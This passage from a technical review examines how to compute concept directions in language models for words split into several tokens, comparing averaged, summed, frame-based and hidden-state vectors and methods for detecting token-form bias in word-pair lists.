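Averaging the pieces' vectors worked better than copying the longest piece's vector, so the other pieces seem to contribute something useful. Rescaling the unembeddings more than doubled the initial loss, probably because it raised the new tokens' scores in contexts where they don't belong. Rescaling the input embeddings helped slightly. These results are a reason to check the effect of rescaling before using it on averaged unembeddings, although they come from predicting Hindi text, which is a different task from estimating a concept direction.

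A bias from token form is more serious for concept directions than the loss of length. Put tokens that start a word at 1 on a word-start axis and tokens that continue a word at 0. A single-token word has the coordinate 1, and the average for a word of k tokens has the coordinate 1/k. Suppose that the tokenizer splits 20% of the male words on a list and 60% of the female words, always into two tokens. The mean coordinates are then

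male: 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · ½ = 0.9
female: 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · ½ = 0.7.

The male⇒female difference includes −0.2 along the word-start axis, which does not reflect a difference in meaning. If one unit on this axis is as long as the concept part and at right angles to it, the estimate is off by about 11 degrees, as with a mismatch of 0.2 in capitals. Adding more pairs won't correct this error, because tokenizers tend to split feminine words more often.

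The bias also affects gender scores computed from context vectors with this direction. The score changes with the odds that the next token starts a word, just as the French⇒German score changed with the odds of a capital. So the model would appear to shift towards "female" in the middle of every long word.

### Sums instead of averages

Adding the vectors without dividing by k gives the same direction for any one word, so the cosine between two words' vectors doesn't change. Dividing by k matters when you subtract one word's vector from another's and the words have different numbers of tokens. It also affects how much each pair contributes to the mean. The table again assumes that "Medizinerin" is the token for "Mediziner" followed by "in".

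| Pair | Difference of averages | Difference of sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, 1961 | (γ(1) − γ(0)) / 4 | γ(1) − γ(0) |
| Mediziner, Medizinerin | (γ(in) − γ(Mediziner)) / 2 | γ(in) |
| prince, princess | (γ(prin) + γ(cess)) / 2 − γ(prince) | γ(prin) + γ(cess) − γ(prince) |

For the two years, both methods give the same direction as the first-differing-token rule, but averaging makes the vector a quarter as long. Pairs of long words that differ in a single token therefore have little influence on a mean of averages.

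The difference between two words' summed token vectors depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding the same vector z to every unembedding doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it changes the difference of sums by (k_b − k_a)z, where k_a and k_b are the two words' token counts. Differences of averages don't change, because the weights for each word add up to one. For the German pair, the sum seems clearly better before z is added, because it isolates the feminine suffix while the average also subtracts half of the vector for the word for a doctor. Adding z turns the difference of sums into γ(in) + z, which can point in almost any direction.

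The same problem affects the word-start bias of sums. In the gender example, the female words average 0.4 more continuation tokens, so the bias is 0.4 times the coordinate of a continuation token. The bias is zero if continuation tokens are at 0 on the axis, and −0.2 if the origin is moved halfway between the two kinds of token. Centring the unembeddings fixes the origin by convention, but that choice has no basis in the log-odds formula.

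### How much of a word its pieces contain

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared the summed vectors of a word's pieces with the vector of the whole word. They collected 3,432 English words that six models all store as a single token and that can also be split into two other tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They added the vectors of the two pieces and used four fifths of the words to fit a rotation from these sums to the whole-word vectors. For each remaining word, they checked whether the whole-word vector closest to the rotated sum was that word's own.

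Adding the pieces' vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference. Because every word had two pieces, averaging would have given the same results as adding. The match was strong in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse but only moderate in the Llama 3 models, where it was mostly limited to the input embeddings. The match was better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for root words, such as "progress". This is encouraging for derived words, which the single-token filter removes most often.

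The match may partly reflect spelling rather than meaning. Peng and colleagues also predicted a word's length from the summed vectors far better than chance, so the sums contain information about form that could help identify the right word.

In their test of unembeddings on 500 artificially split words, Gong and colleagues also tried the average of both pieces, without fitting a rotation:

| Model | First piece | Average of both pieces |
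|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2% | 52.4% |

The average did better in four of the five models, by about 3 to 10 points, so the second piece adds some information about the word. Even the best average misses a third of the words.

Words that the tokenizer actually splits may be harder to represent with an average. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) gave models new tokens for biomedical words, set each new token's input embedding to the average of the embeddings of the word's original pieces, and asked for definitions. Another model judged the answers. On average across eight models, 18.6% of the definitions were correct, compared with 95.8% when the models received the original pieces. For names and phrases such as "spill the beans", the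 figures were 6.7% and 90.0%.

Dobler and colleagues argue that the meaning of a split word is largely absent from the stored embeddings of its pieces. They give the example of "palatable", split into "pal", "at" and "able". The model's layers have to combine the pieces before the word's meaning is available. The argument applies less directly to unembeddings, because a fragment like "prin" must score highly where "princess" is likely to come next. It applies more to the unembeddings of a word's later tokens, which the model predicts only after processing the beginning of the word.

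### Parts and wholes with split words included

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, used combined token vectors to revisit thing⇒part, the one concept that had failed in the original study of LLaMA-2. They point out that the original study's 13 pairs mixed several kinds of part. Because they kept words split into several tokens, they had 1,742 pairs, taken from a database of common knowledge and from lists of features that people associate with objects. They excluded multiword expressions.

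They wrote that they "aggregated" the vectors of split words, without specifying whether they summed or averaged them. They acknowledged that this probably adds noise, but accepted it in exchange for the larger list. Otherwise they followed the original method. They ran it on LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version, and also on 3,249 pairs that the chat model generated. The results for unembeddings were:

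| Model | Source of pairs | Projection above zero | Projection above every random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | People and database | 69% | 13% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | People and database | 73% | 14% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Chat model | 80% | 26% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Chat model | 81% | 28% |

Input embeddings gave similar results. The pairs share some direction, but more than a quarter of those from people and the database point the wrong way. So the earlier failure probably wasn't due only to having too few pairs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the study doesn't report the single-token pairs separately, and combining vectors could have caused some of the scatter.

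Even the positive projections are hard to interpret. The random pairs had a standard deviation of 1.41, or √2, which is what whitening produces for the difference between two random tokens. This suggests that the baseline used single tokens and so had none of the effects of combining token vectors. If the tokenizer splits names of parts more often than names of whole objects, most part-whole pairs could share a difference due to tokenization that the random pairs lack.

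The mean difference also doesn't depend on which part belongs to which whole, since

(1/n) Σᵢ [γ(partᵢ) − γ(wholeᵢ)] = mean of the parts − mean of the wholes.

Swapping the parts, so that a bird has wheels and a car has feathers, changes neither this direction nor the pairs' average projection onto it. A positive average therefore shows that the words for parts, as a group, differ from the words for wholes, which could be due to token form, frequency or subject matter.

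Proietti and Lenci found much clearer directions within classes of objects. Vehicle pairs had an average projection of 33 onto the vehicle direction and about zero onto the directions for mammals, birds and buildings. The other classes averaged 32 to 44 on their own direction and −2 to 9 on the others. They conclude that the model represents several class-specific relations instead of a general one.

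Repeated words could produce much of this pattern. The vehicle list has 51 pairs but only seven vehicles, so each vehicle occurs about seven times. Suppose that all the words' whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 64, which is typical in 4,096 dimensions, and that all the parts are different. When one pair for "car" is left out, about six others still contribute to the direction, so the projection would be about 20 even if the vectors contained no information about parts. Words for similar vehicles also have similar vectors, which would increase the projection further. The researchers acknowledge that similarity between the whole objects seems to drive the result. So the class directions may mostly distinguish vehicles from other things, and they don't show that thing⇒part would have succeeded with better-chosen pairs.

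### Words as ordered frames

The Frame Representation Hypothesis of Valois and colleagues keeps a word's token vectors separate and in order. A word of k tokens becomes a matrix with k columns:

W = [γ(t₁) γ(t₂) … γ(tₖ)].

A sequence of token vectors, written as the columns of a matrix, is called a frame if no column is a linear combination of the others. The hypothesis is that models represent words as frames. "Admit" and "mitad" then have different matrices because they have the same columns in the opposite order.

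To compare two words, the researchers first subtract the average unembedding from each token's vector. They then compare the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on, using the causal inner product. For words A and B with k₁ and k₂ tokens, the correlation is

ρ(A, B) = Σⱼ ⟨aⱼ, bⱼ⟩ / √(k₁k₂),

where the sum stops at the end of the shorter word and each token vector has length one. A word's correlation with itself is 1. For "admit" and "mitad", the formula gives the cosine between "ad" and "mit", which should be close to zero if the two tokens are unrelated.

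A concept is the average of the frames of words that share it. The researchers take these words from Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups synonyms across languages, so the entry for "car" also contains the Spanish "coche". They add columns of zeros to the matrices of shorter words, sum all the matrices, and find the matrix closest to the sum whose columns are orthogonal and have length one. For male⇒female, they subtract one concept's frame from the other's and find the closest such matrix to the difference.

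For most models, less than 1% of the database's entries are single tokens, so this method can use far more words than the standard one. But it also gives every column the same length. If only one word in a hundred has a fourth token, that word alone determines the direction of the fourth column, yet the column counts as much as the first.

### Words split at different places

Comparing tokens by position works well when the tokenizer splits related words at corresponding places. For 1960 and 1961, the first three columns cancel and the fourth gives γ(1) − γ(0) at full length. For "Mediziner" and "Medizinerin", the first column cancels and the second is γ(in). Comparing by position also avoids the word-start bias of averages, because it compares first tokens only with first tokens.

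Frame correlation works badly when two words share a token but have it in different positions. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "well" whole and splits "unwell" into "un" and "well" (ignoring leading spaces). Frame correlation compares "well" with "un" and never uses the second token of "unwell", so it is probably near zero. The averages of the two words' token vectors have a cosine of about 0.71, because both contain "well".

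The same shift damages the direction for "un-". Averaging the position-by-position differences over many such pairs, before any rescaling, gives

first column: γ(un) − mean of the base words
second column: mean of the base words.

The second column contains nothing about negation. A difference of sums would be γ(un) for every pair. Suffixes are a problem because their column depends on the number of tokens in the base. "-er" is in the second column after a one-token base and in the third after a two-token base, so the evidence for one suffix is spread over two columns.

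A leading space can change how a tokenizer splits a word. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "together" but not " together", so the frame method would compare " together" only with "to", the first token of "together", although the two strings are the same word. Conversely, if a tokenizer splits "basalt" into "bas" and "alt", the word has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the French "bas", because their first tokens are identical. Keeping the order of tokens therefore doesn't stop unrelated words from appearing similar when they share a token.

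### Tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3

Valois and colleagues first tested whether the token vectors within each word are linearly independent. They were in more than 99% of words in the three model families, and in nearly all words of up to three or four tokens. The proportion fell for longer words, most quickly in Phi 3.

Linear independence among a word's token vectors is weak evidence that frames capture meaning. As the researchers note, independence is easy to achieve in thousands of dimensions, and a few random vectors would almost always pass the same test. The most obvious exceptions are words that repeat a token. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "1999" into a "1" and three "9"s, and the three "9" vectors are identical. Database entries with five or more tokens are mostly compounds and expressions, which have more chances to repeat a token. The test therefore shows that most words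 fit the mathematical definition of a frame, but it provides little evidence about whether words with similar meanings have similar frames.

In a second test, which bears more directly on meaning, the researchers projected words onto the frames of their own concepts and found positive values, while random frames gave values near zero. But they don't mention leaving out the tested word when computing its concept. If it was included, small groups of synonyms would give positive projections even if their vectors reflected no shared meaning. Related spellings such as "automobile" and "automóvil" may also share tokens, which could raise the projections. A leave-one-out test that excluded words with shared tokens would remove both effects.

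The researchers also used concept frames to guide text generation. At each step, the method takes the model's few most likely next tokens and tries adding each one to the text. It chooses the token that gives the strongest correlation between the context vectors at the last few positions and the concept frame. In their illustration, a "vegetarian" concept would make the model continue "I like" with "fruits" instead of "beef" or "football".

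With this definition, the columns don't line up with words. The first column of the concept frame comes from the first tokens of words, but the method compares it with the earliest of the last few positions, which can be anywhere in a word. Also, these models process text from left to right, so adding a candidate token changes only the newest context vector. The choice between candidates then depends only on the last column of the concept frame, which comes from the words with the most tokens. For a concept expressed mainly by short words, this discards most of the evidence.

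The measured effects were nevertheless in the intended direction. The main experiment used the difference between "woman" and "man" and at least 1,000 prompts in each language. Without guidance, the output of Llama 3.1 70B drifted towards "man". Guidance countered this more strongly when the method could choose among more candidates, though too many candidates can make the text incoherent. Hindi and Thai text shifted more than text in the six European languages, but less consistently. Susceptibility to guidance was similar across the Llama 3.1 models, increased with size in Gemma 2 and decreased with size in Phi 3. Gemma 2 and Phi 3 were tested only in English.

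The main weakness of this experiment is that it measures success with the same score that the method maximises when choosing tokens, so an increase is almost guaranteed, whatever the concept frame represents. The text samples provide some independent support. When Llama 3.1 8B described women, guidance towards "woman" produced more text about biological traits, and guidance towards "man" produced more about leadership and social position. However, these are individual examples. The researchers also didn't run the same procedure with averages or first tokens, so the experiment can't show whether keeping the tokens in order made a difference.

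## Whole-word vectors built by the model

Averages and frames are both made of stored vectors, and a token's stored vector is the same in every word that contains it. The model starts from these vectors, and each layer updates the vector at every token using the tokens before it. The updated vector at a token after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state at "cess" can therefore represent the whole of "princess", so a researcher can run a split word through the model and use the hidden state at its last token as the word's vector.

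Researchers usually take the state at the word's last token. Most current language models process text from left to right, so this is the first state that can depend on all of the word's tokens. For example, the state at "prin" is the same whether "cess" or "ces" comes next.

### Evidence that models assemble split words

*From Tokens to Words* provides the main evidence that the last token's state represents the whole word. The researchers took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They labelled each hidden state as a word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. This was 89% accurate for last-token states at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 61% accurate for states from the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete.

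They also split words that have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and searched for the input embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. The original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words and for 66% of words with a typo.

For words that the tokenizer actually splits, the researchers used Patchscopes to test whether the model could repeat the word from a single hidden state. It repeated 64% of the words from states at layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% from at least one layer. The real words that the classifier rejected in the nonword experiment were often rare, such as "Unitarianism". Hidden states may therefore be least reliable for the rare derived words that the single-token filter removes most often.

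Interventions suggest that the assembled whole-word vector affects the model's output. When the researchers split country names into two pieces and asked for the capital, the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the feed-forward updates that pointed to the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Deleting the same number of random updates lowered accuracy only to 74%.

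### What happens in the first layers

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026) locates the start of this process more precisely. It splits a single-token word into pieces and compares the state at the last piece with the state that the whole-word token produces. It measures success by the cosine between these two states near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine is 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

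Because these two words share their last piece, any difference at that piece must come from the first one. The researchers copied the output of a single attention layer from the successful word into the failed one and measured how much closer this brought the result to "poor". Copying the output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since the paper counts from zero) closed 53% of the gap on average, more than copying from any other layer. They ran a similar test on pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap in this test, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward part closed 53%. Attention thus carries information from the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward part combines the two.

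The two studies disagree about this second step. *From Tokens to Words* describes it as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. The 2026 paper argues against a discrete lookup because gradually strengthening the feed-forward output improved the result smoothly. This evidence doesn't seem decisive to me, because the average would also look smooth if different words improved suddenly at different strengths.

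Words with more pieces take more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were mostly assembled by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6. The number of layers also varied across the twelve models tested, depending on how each model represents token positions. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, needed one to five layers, while older models that learn a vector for each position needed five to ten. A layer that works well for one model may therefore be too early for another.

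These layers are earlier than the ones where *From Tokens to Words* could read the word most easily. The results are compatible because copying activations shows where information about the first piece arrives, while comparing states with embeddings shows where the result looks most like a stored word.

The way a word is split also matters. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. A simple linear score computed from early-layer states separated the most successful splits from the least successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in ordinary text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A researcher could use such a score to screen a word list, but would first need to check it on words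 without their own token, such as "princess", because the study covers only words that have one.

### From a hidden state to an unembedding

A hidden state represents a word that the model has just read, while an unembedding scores a word that it might write next. *From Tokens to Words* converts one into the other in three steps:

1. Run the split word through the model and use Patchscopes to find the earliest layer whose state at the last token lets the model repeat the word. Call this state r. Leave the word out if no layer works.
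2. Run every token in the existing vocabulary through the model on its own, and find the rotation that best maps the tokens' states at that layer to their unembeddings. Apply this rotation to r. A second rotation gives the input embedding.
3. Adjust all the new vectors with one further linear map for each table, trained briefly on text while the rest of the model stays fixed.

If h(t) is the state of token t at the chosen layer, the rotation T in the second step is the solution to

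minimise Σₜ |T h(t) − γ(t)|², subject to TᵀT = I.

The condition allows T to rotate or reflect the vectors but not to stretch them. The procedure scales all vectors to a standard length before fitting T, then rescales the new vectors to the average length of the vocabulary's vectors.

The researchers added words to Llama-2-7B in this way and compared the results with those from averaging the pieces' embeddings and unembeddings. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct. For added words, a prediction counts as correct only if it is the new whole-word token.

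| Text | Added words: average | Added words: hidden state | All tokens: original model | All tokens: average | All tokens: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Hidden states did better on all three texts, by far the most in Arabic. The comparison favours them somewhat, because it includes only words that the model could repeat from a hidden state. The new unembeddings may also still score too low in English. Accuracy on the added words rises from 17.1% to 28.4% if the word's original first piece also counts as correct, so the model often starts to spell out a word that now has its own token. This matters less for a concept direction, because an error shared by both words in a pair cancels when we subtract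 their vectors.

For two words a and b whose states come from the same layer, the rotation gives, apart from rescaling,

γ̂(b) − γ̂(a) = T(r(b) − r(a)).

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't reduce any difference in token form between the two states. Using states from different layers can add another error, because the two words go through different rotations, which may not agree. If "prince" keeps its stored unembedding while "princess" gets a converted one, their difference also includes the conversion error. Tokenizers split feminine words more often, so this error would tend to point the same way in many pairs on a gender list. Converting both words from the same layer is safer, even when one has its own token.

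### When averages still do better

*Defragmenting Language Models* (April 2026) tested the same conversion in 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers added the same words each time and varied only the starting vectors. They then trained the embeddings briefly and tested the model on topic classification and reading comprehension. The converted hidden states gave the best results for most languages in non-Latin scripts, beating other methods by about 20 points in several. Averaging the pieces worked best for languages in the Latin script. The converted hidden states also did poorly in languages the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic.

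The results probably differ between scripts because Latin-script pieces often have meaning on their own, while the pieces of an Odia word may be single bytes. The quality of a hidden state also depends on how well the model has learned the language. These tests measure task performance after some training, so they don't show which vectors would give the better concept direction.

The study also found that models assemble parts of words before the whole word. When "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the state at "ay" after the first layer, and the whole name from the state at "la" after the fifth. The study's method, FragMend, adds such fragments to the vocabulary. A fragment can occur in many words, as "the" does in "they" and "either", and each occurrence gives a different state, so FragMend must choose one or average them. Taking the state from the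 earliest layer at which the model could repeat the fragment worked better than averaging in Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, and about equally well in Amharic.

### Learning an input embedding directly

Dobler and colleagues skip the conversion and search for an embedding that has the same effect as the original pieces. They collect up to 25 short passages containing a word such as "palatable" and run each one twice, once with the pieces and once with a single new token. They then adjust the new token's embedding e to minimise the average of

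|h_e(i) − h(i)|²

over the tokens i that come after the word. Here h(i) is the final-layer state with the original pieces, and h_e(i) is the state with the new token. The rest of the model stays fixed.

In the test of biomedical definitions, these embeddings scored 74.4% across eight models, compared with 18.6% for averaged embeddings. Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, and the other seven models averaged about 85%. Llama-3.2-3B uses the same vectors for input and output, and the search had produced an embedding with such a large norm that the model kept generating that token. Adding a next-word prediction term to the objective fixed this and raised the average over all eight models to 83.3%.

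The method can't produce an unembedding, because the original model has no score for the new token for the search to match. It could supply directions between input embeddings, but the log-odds formula needs unembeddings, which require a separate method. The failure of Llama-3.2-3B shows that an embedding that works well as input may be unusable as output.

### Which tokens' states to use

One can represent a word by its first token's state, or by the average of all its tokens' states, instead of by its last token's state. Researchers call this choice pooling and often test it by training a small classifier to predict a grammatical property from the pooled vector.

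Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for number, case, gender and tense in 17 languages. They used mT5 and ByT5, two similar models, of which the second reads text byte by byte:

| Model | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 82.57% | 75.28% |
| ByT5 | 82.86% | 76.40% |

The last token also usually works better than the first. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine pooling rules in the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Predicting the grammatical case of Finnish nouns from mBERT's sixth layer was 33.0% accurate with the first token and 90.7% accurate with the last. The last token did better on every one of the 14 grammatical tasks except Arabic case. A small network trained to weight the tokens gave the last one the most weight for more than 80% of words.

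The gap between the first and last tokens was smaller in higher layers. These two models process text in both directions, so the first token's state can gradually incorporate information from the end of the word. This can't happen at any layer of a left-to-right model like Llama, so the first token is an even worse choice there.

These results don't show which rule is best for meaning. Finnish and most of the other languages tested mark grammar at the ends of words, so the last token often contains the suffix the classifier needs. A suffix can also mark a concept like male⇒female, as in "Mediziner" and "Medizinerin", but the difference between a doctor and a lawyer is in the stem.

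The best rule does change when the task depends more on meaning. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues, 2023) trained XLM-RoBERTa to find words for events, such as attacks, in English text and then tested it in other languages. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | First token | Last token | Average | Learned weights |
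|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 42.0 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 58.0 |
| Korean | 65.4 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 63.1 |
| Turkish | 59.5 | 47.9 | 52.2 | 57.8 |
| Spanish | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 |

Arabic attaches words such as "and" to the front of a verb, so the first token may carry no information about the event. Turkish and Korean add endings, so the last token may be uninformative instead. The choice of rule mattered much less when the researchers trained and tested in the same language. The best and worst rules then differed by 2.5 points in Arabic and 3.3 in Korean. Much of the gap therefore comes from applying a classifier trained on English words to words built differently.

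*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) tested BERT and other models and found that, with few exceptions, averaging the hidden states of a word's tokens worked best for judging how similar two words are. The best layer to use depended on whether the tokenizer had split both words, one or neither. Pairs of split words also generally looked more similar than pairs that included an unsplit word, so hidden states still reflect how words were tokenized.

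None of these comparisons used a left-to-right model, the kind that concept directions usually come from. In such a model, an average over a word's tokens includes states from before the word was complete, which is a reason to prefer the last token. A direct test would compute the direction both ways from the same pairs and compare how well each predicts held-out pairs.

### Separating meaning from spelling

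A hidden state contains much more than a word's meaning, including its spelling and what might come next. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found a way to bring out one kind of information at a time in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had identified two groups of attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. One group copies the meanings of earlier words and the other copies their exact tokens. What a head copies depends on two of its weight matrices, V, which extracts information from a hidden state, and O, which writes it to the new position. The researchers added up the products for the 80 strongest heads in a group,

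L = Σ O V,

and multiplied hidden states by L.

Feucht and colleagues tested the result on analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", where the nearest word should be "Beijing". Each word's vector was the state at its last token when the word followed a short prefix, such as "She travelled to". For capitals, accuracy rose from 47% with the raw states to 80% with the meaning-copying heads. The token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding", where accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 30% for the raw states. Plural nouns worked with both groups of heads, but plural verbs ("search", "searches") worked only with the token-copying group, perhaps because a verb's plural marks agreement and hardly changes its meaning.

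As a control, they summed the matrices of all the model's attention heads. This sum did worse than the better of the two groups on most tasks. Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, so the useful information occupies a fairly small part of the space.

Like whitening, multiplying by L can shrink the part of a mean difference that comes from token form, but it doesn't remove the mismatches in the word list. With the meaning-copying heads, differences in spelling should shrink relative to the concept part, though the analogy scores don't measure this directly. The evidence also comes from a single model, and the nearest word was chosen only from the words in the same task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

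### Concepts of several tokens

In August 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced Concept Lens, a method for finding phrases such as "black hole" in a model's hidden states. It first takes single tokens, such as "black", that an existing method can read from a state, and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. It then builds a vector for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well they match the state.

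To build the vector, the method puts the phrase C in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It takes the hidden states from this unrelated sentence instead of from the phrase itself, and computes

v(C) = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ),

where t runs over positions in the sentence, μₜ is the usual state at that position, and the weights αₜ add up to one. This works because information about the phrase remains in the states of later tokens.

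The design has an advantage for concept directions. Subtracting the vectors of two words cancels μₜ and leaves

v(b) − v(a) = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(b) − hₜ(a)).

Both states come from the same token of the same sentence, so it matters less whether a word ends in a continuation token. The states may still hold some information about how the tokenizer split the word.

These vectors identified 98.0% to 99.8% of the 500 artificially split words, depending on the model, compared with at most 66.8% for the first piece or an average. All 500 words have their own token, which makes them easier to identify than rare words that the tokenizer always splits.

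Finding an unstated concept was harder. On 2,400 prompts that only hinted at a phrase, the method ranked the right one in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which token-reading method it started from. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts did so 21.7% of the time. Most failures happened because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it by hand, the success rate was 80.2% to 98.8%.

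They also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model. The answer that fits the new concept then ranked in the top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random vectors. The vectors therefore influence the model's answers, although the replacement often fails.

### What a difference of hidden states measures

A word's hidden state depends on the layer, prompt and position, whereas a token has only one unembedding. Feucht and colleagues found that analogies about currencies were much less accurate without the prefix, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency on its own. Researchers who compute a concept direction from hidden states should therefore report the layer, prompt and pooling rule, and use the same ones for both words in a pair.

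The log-odds formula also changes its meaning. At the final layer, the hidden state after a word w is the context vector for whatever comes next, λ(x, w). For two possible next tokens y and z,

(λ(x, queen) − λ(x, king))·(γ(y) − γ(z))

is the change in the log-odds of y over z when the text contains "queen" instead of "king". If the odds of " her" over " his" are 1 to 4 after "king" and 9 to 1 after "queen", the product is log 36, or about 3.6. The formula works just as well for "prince" and "princess", however many tokens they have. But it describes the effect of a word that is already in the text, whereas a difference of unembeddings describes how likely the model is to write one word instead of the other.

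This makes final-layer differences a natural choice for steering, because they are differences between context vectors and a researcher can add them directly to another context vector. But they also include effects unrelated to the concept. The model may predict the ending "in" after "Mediziner" but not after "Medizinerin", so the difference between the two states partly reflects whether the word can continue. In earlier layers, no exact formula connects a difference between states to the model's output.

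Converting the states to unembeddings makes the formula hold again, but only for the model with the enlarged vocabulary, where the log-odds of the two new tokens equal λ(x)·(γ̂(b) − γ̂(a)) exactly. The original model still generates "princess" in two steps, so its log-odds may differ. A researcher can check whether they do by computing the original model's log-odds for the complete words over many texts and comparing them with the dot products. If the two differ by about the same amount in every text, the converted vectors give the right direction.

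## Measuring and removing token-form differences

Token form can affect the difference between two words' vectors, whether the vectors come from the vocabulary or from the model's layers. The word list determines how much of this effect remains after averaging, so a researcher should inspect the list before computing a direction.

### A record of each pair

The record should contain each word's token strings exactly as the vocabulary stores them, because printed tokens can hide a leading space. A script can then subtract the first word's properties from the second's in each pair. The table does this for four pairs in LLaMA-2, with a leading space on every word except the Chinese one.

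| Pair | Leading space | Capital | Non-Latin script | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor, actress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ami, Freund | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| flower, 花 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| prince, princess | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The average of each column is the list's mismatch δ for that property. Full capitals need their own column because they are used differently from a single initial capital. Frequency also belongs in the record, though it isn't part of token form, because the second word of a pair is often the rarer one.

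The record shows which mismatches exist but not how much they matter. We can measure their effect by averaging the differences γ(" w") − γ("w") over many words unrelated to the concept, then taking the dot product of this average with the concept direction. In the earlier ten-pair example, where two pairs mix a spaced token with an unspaced one, the estimated direction is (1, −0.8) and a space adds (0, 4). The dot product is −3.2, whereas the correct direction, (1, 0), gives zero. If the second word of every pair had a space and the first didn't, the estimate would be (1, 4) and the dot product 16, but the leave-one-out test would miss the error.

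In a related check on LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues projected all 32,000 unembeddings onto the male⇒female and English⇒French directions and found the two sets of projections uncorrelated. Colouring a plot of these projections by leading space or case would quickly reveal any large form component. This would be less precise than comparing two forms of the same word, because capitalized tokens are often names and so also differ from other tokens in meaning.

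### Matching forms within pairs

The simplest correction is to use the same token form for both words in a pair and drop any pair where this isn't possible. Reif and colleagues did this by computing offsets only from spaced tokens that differ by a single change.

Dropping pairs makes the mean noisier, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let b be the length of the form error divided by the length of the concept part, and let r again be the size of a typical pair's own deviation on the same scale. If the error and the noise are at right angles to the concept, the estimate's cosine with the true direction is about

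1 / √(1 + b² + r²/n).

With r = 3, keeping all ten pairs gives b = 0.8 and a cosine of 0.63, while dropping the two mixed pairs gives b = 0 and a cosine of 0.69. But if a space added 1 unit instead of 4, keeping all ten would give a cosine of 0.72, and dropping the mixed pairs would make the estimate worse. It is therefore worth measuring the effect of a space before discarding pairs from a short list.

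### The same words in another form

A direction computed from " king" and " queen" should also work for "King" and "Queen". To test this, a researcher can compute the direction again from the capitalized forms and compare the two results.

The cosine between the lowercase and capitalized directions is hard to interpret without a baseline. Noise in both estimates lowers it, while peculiarities of the words they share, such as the other meanings of "queen", raise it. Splitting the words into two halves and taking each direction from a different half removes the second effect. One can then compare the lowercase direction from the first half with both the capitalized and lowercase directions from the second. If the two cosines are about equal, case makes little difference.

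Neither cosine will be close to one for a short list. With ten pairs in each half and r = 3, two estimates of exactly the same direction have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + 9/10) ≈ 0.53.

Transfer to held-out pairs is a more practical test. The researcher computes a direction from lowercase pairs and projects capitalized pairs of other words onto it, then does the reverse. The split has to be by word, because " King" and " Queen" aren't really held out if " king" and " queen" helped determine the direction.

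No published study seems to have done this for a whole list, but the steering results on LLaMA-2 allow a comparison for one pair. Let v be the male⇒female steering vector. Its effect on the capitalized pair minus its effect on the lowercase pair is

v·(γ("Queen") − γ("King")) − v·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))
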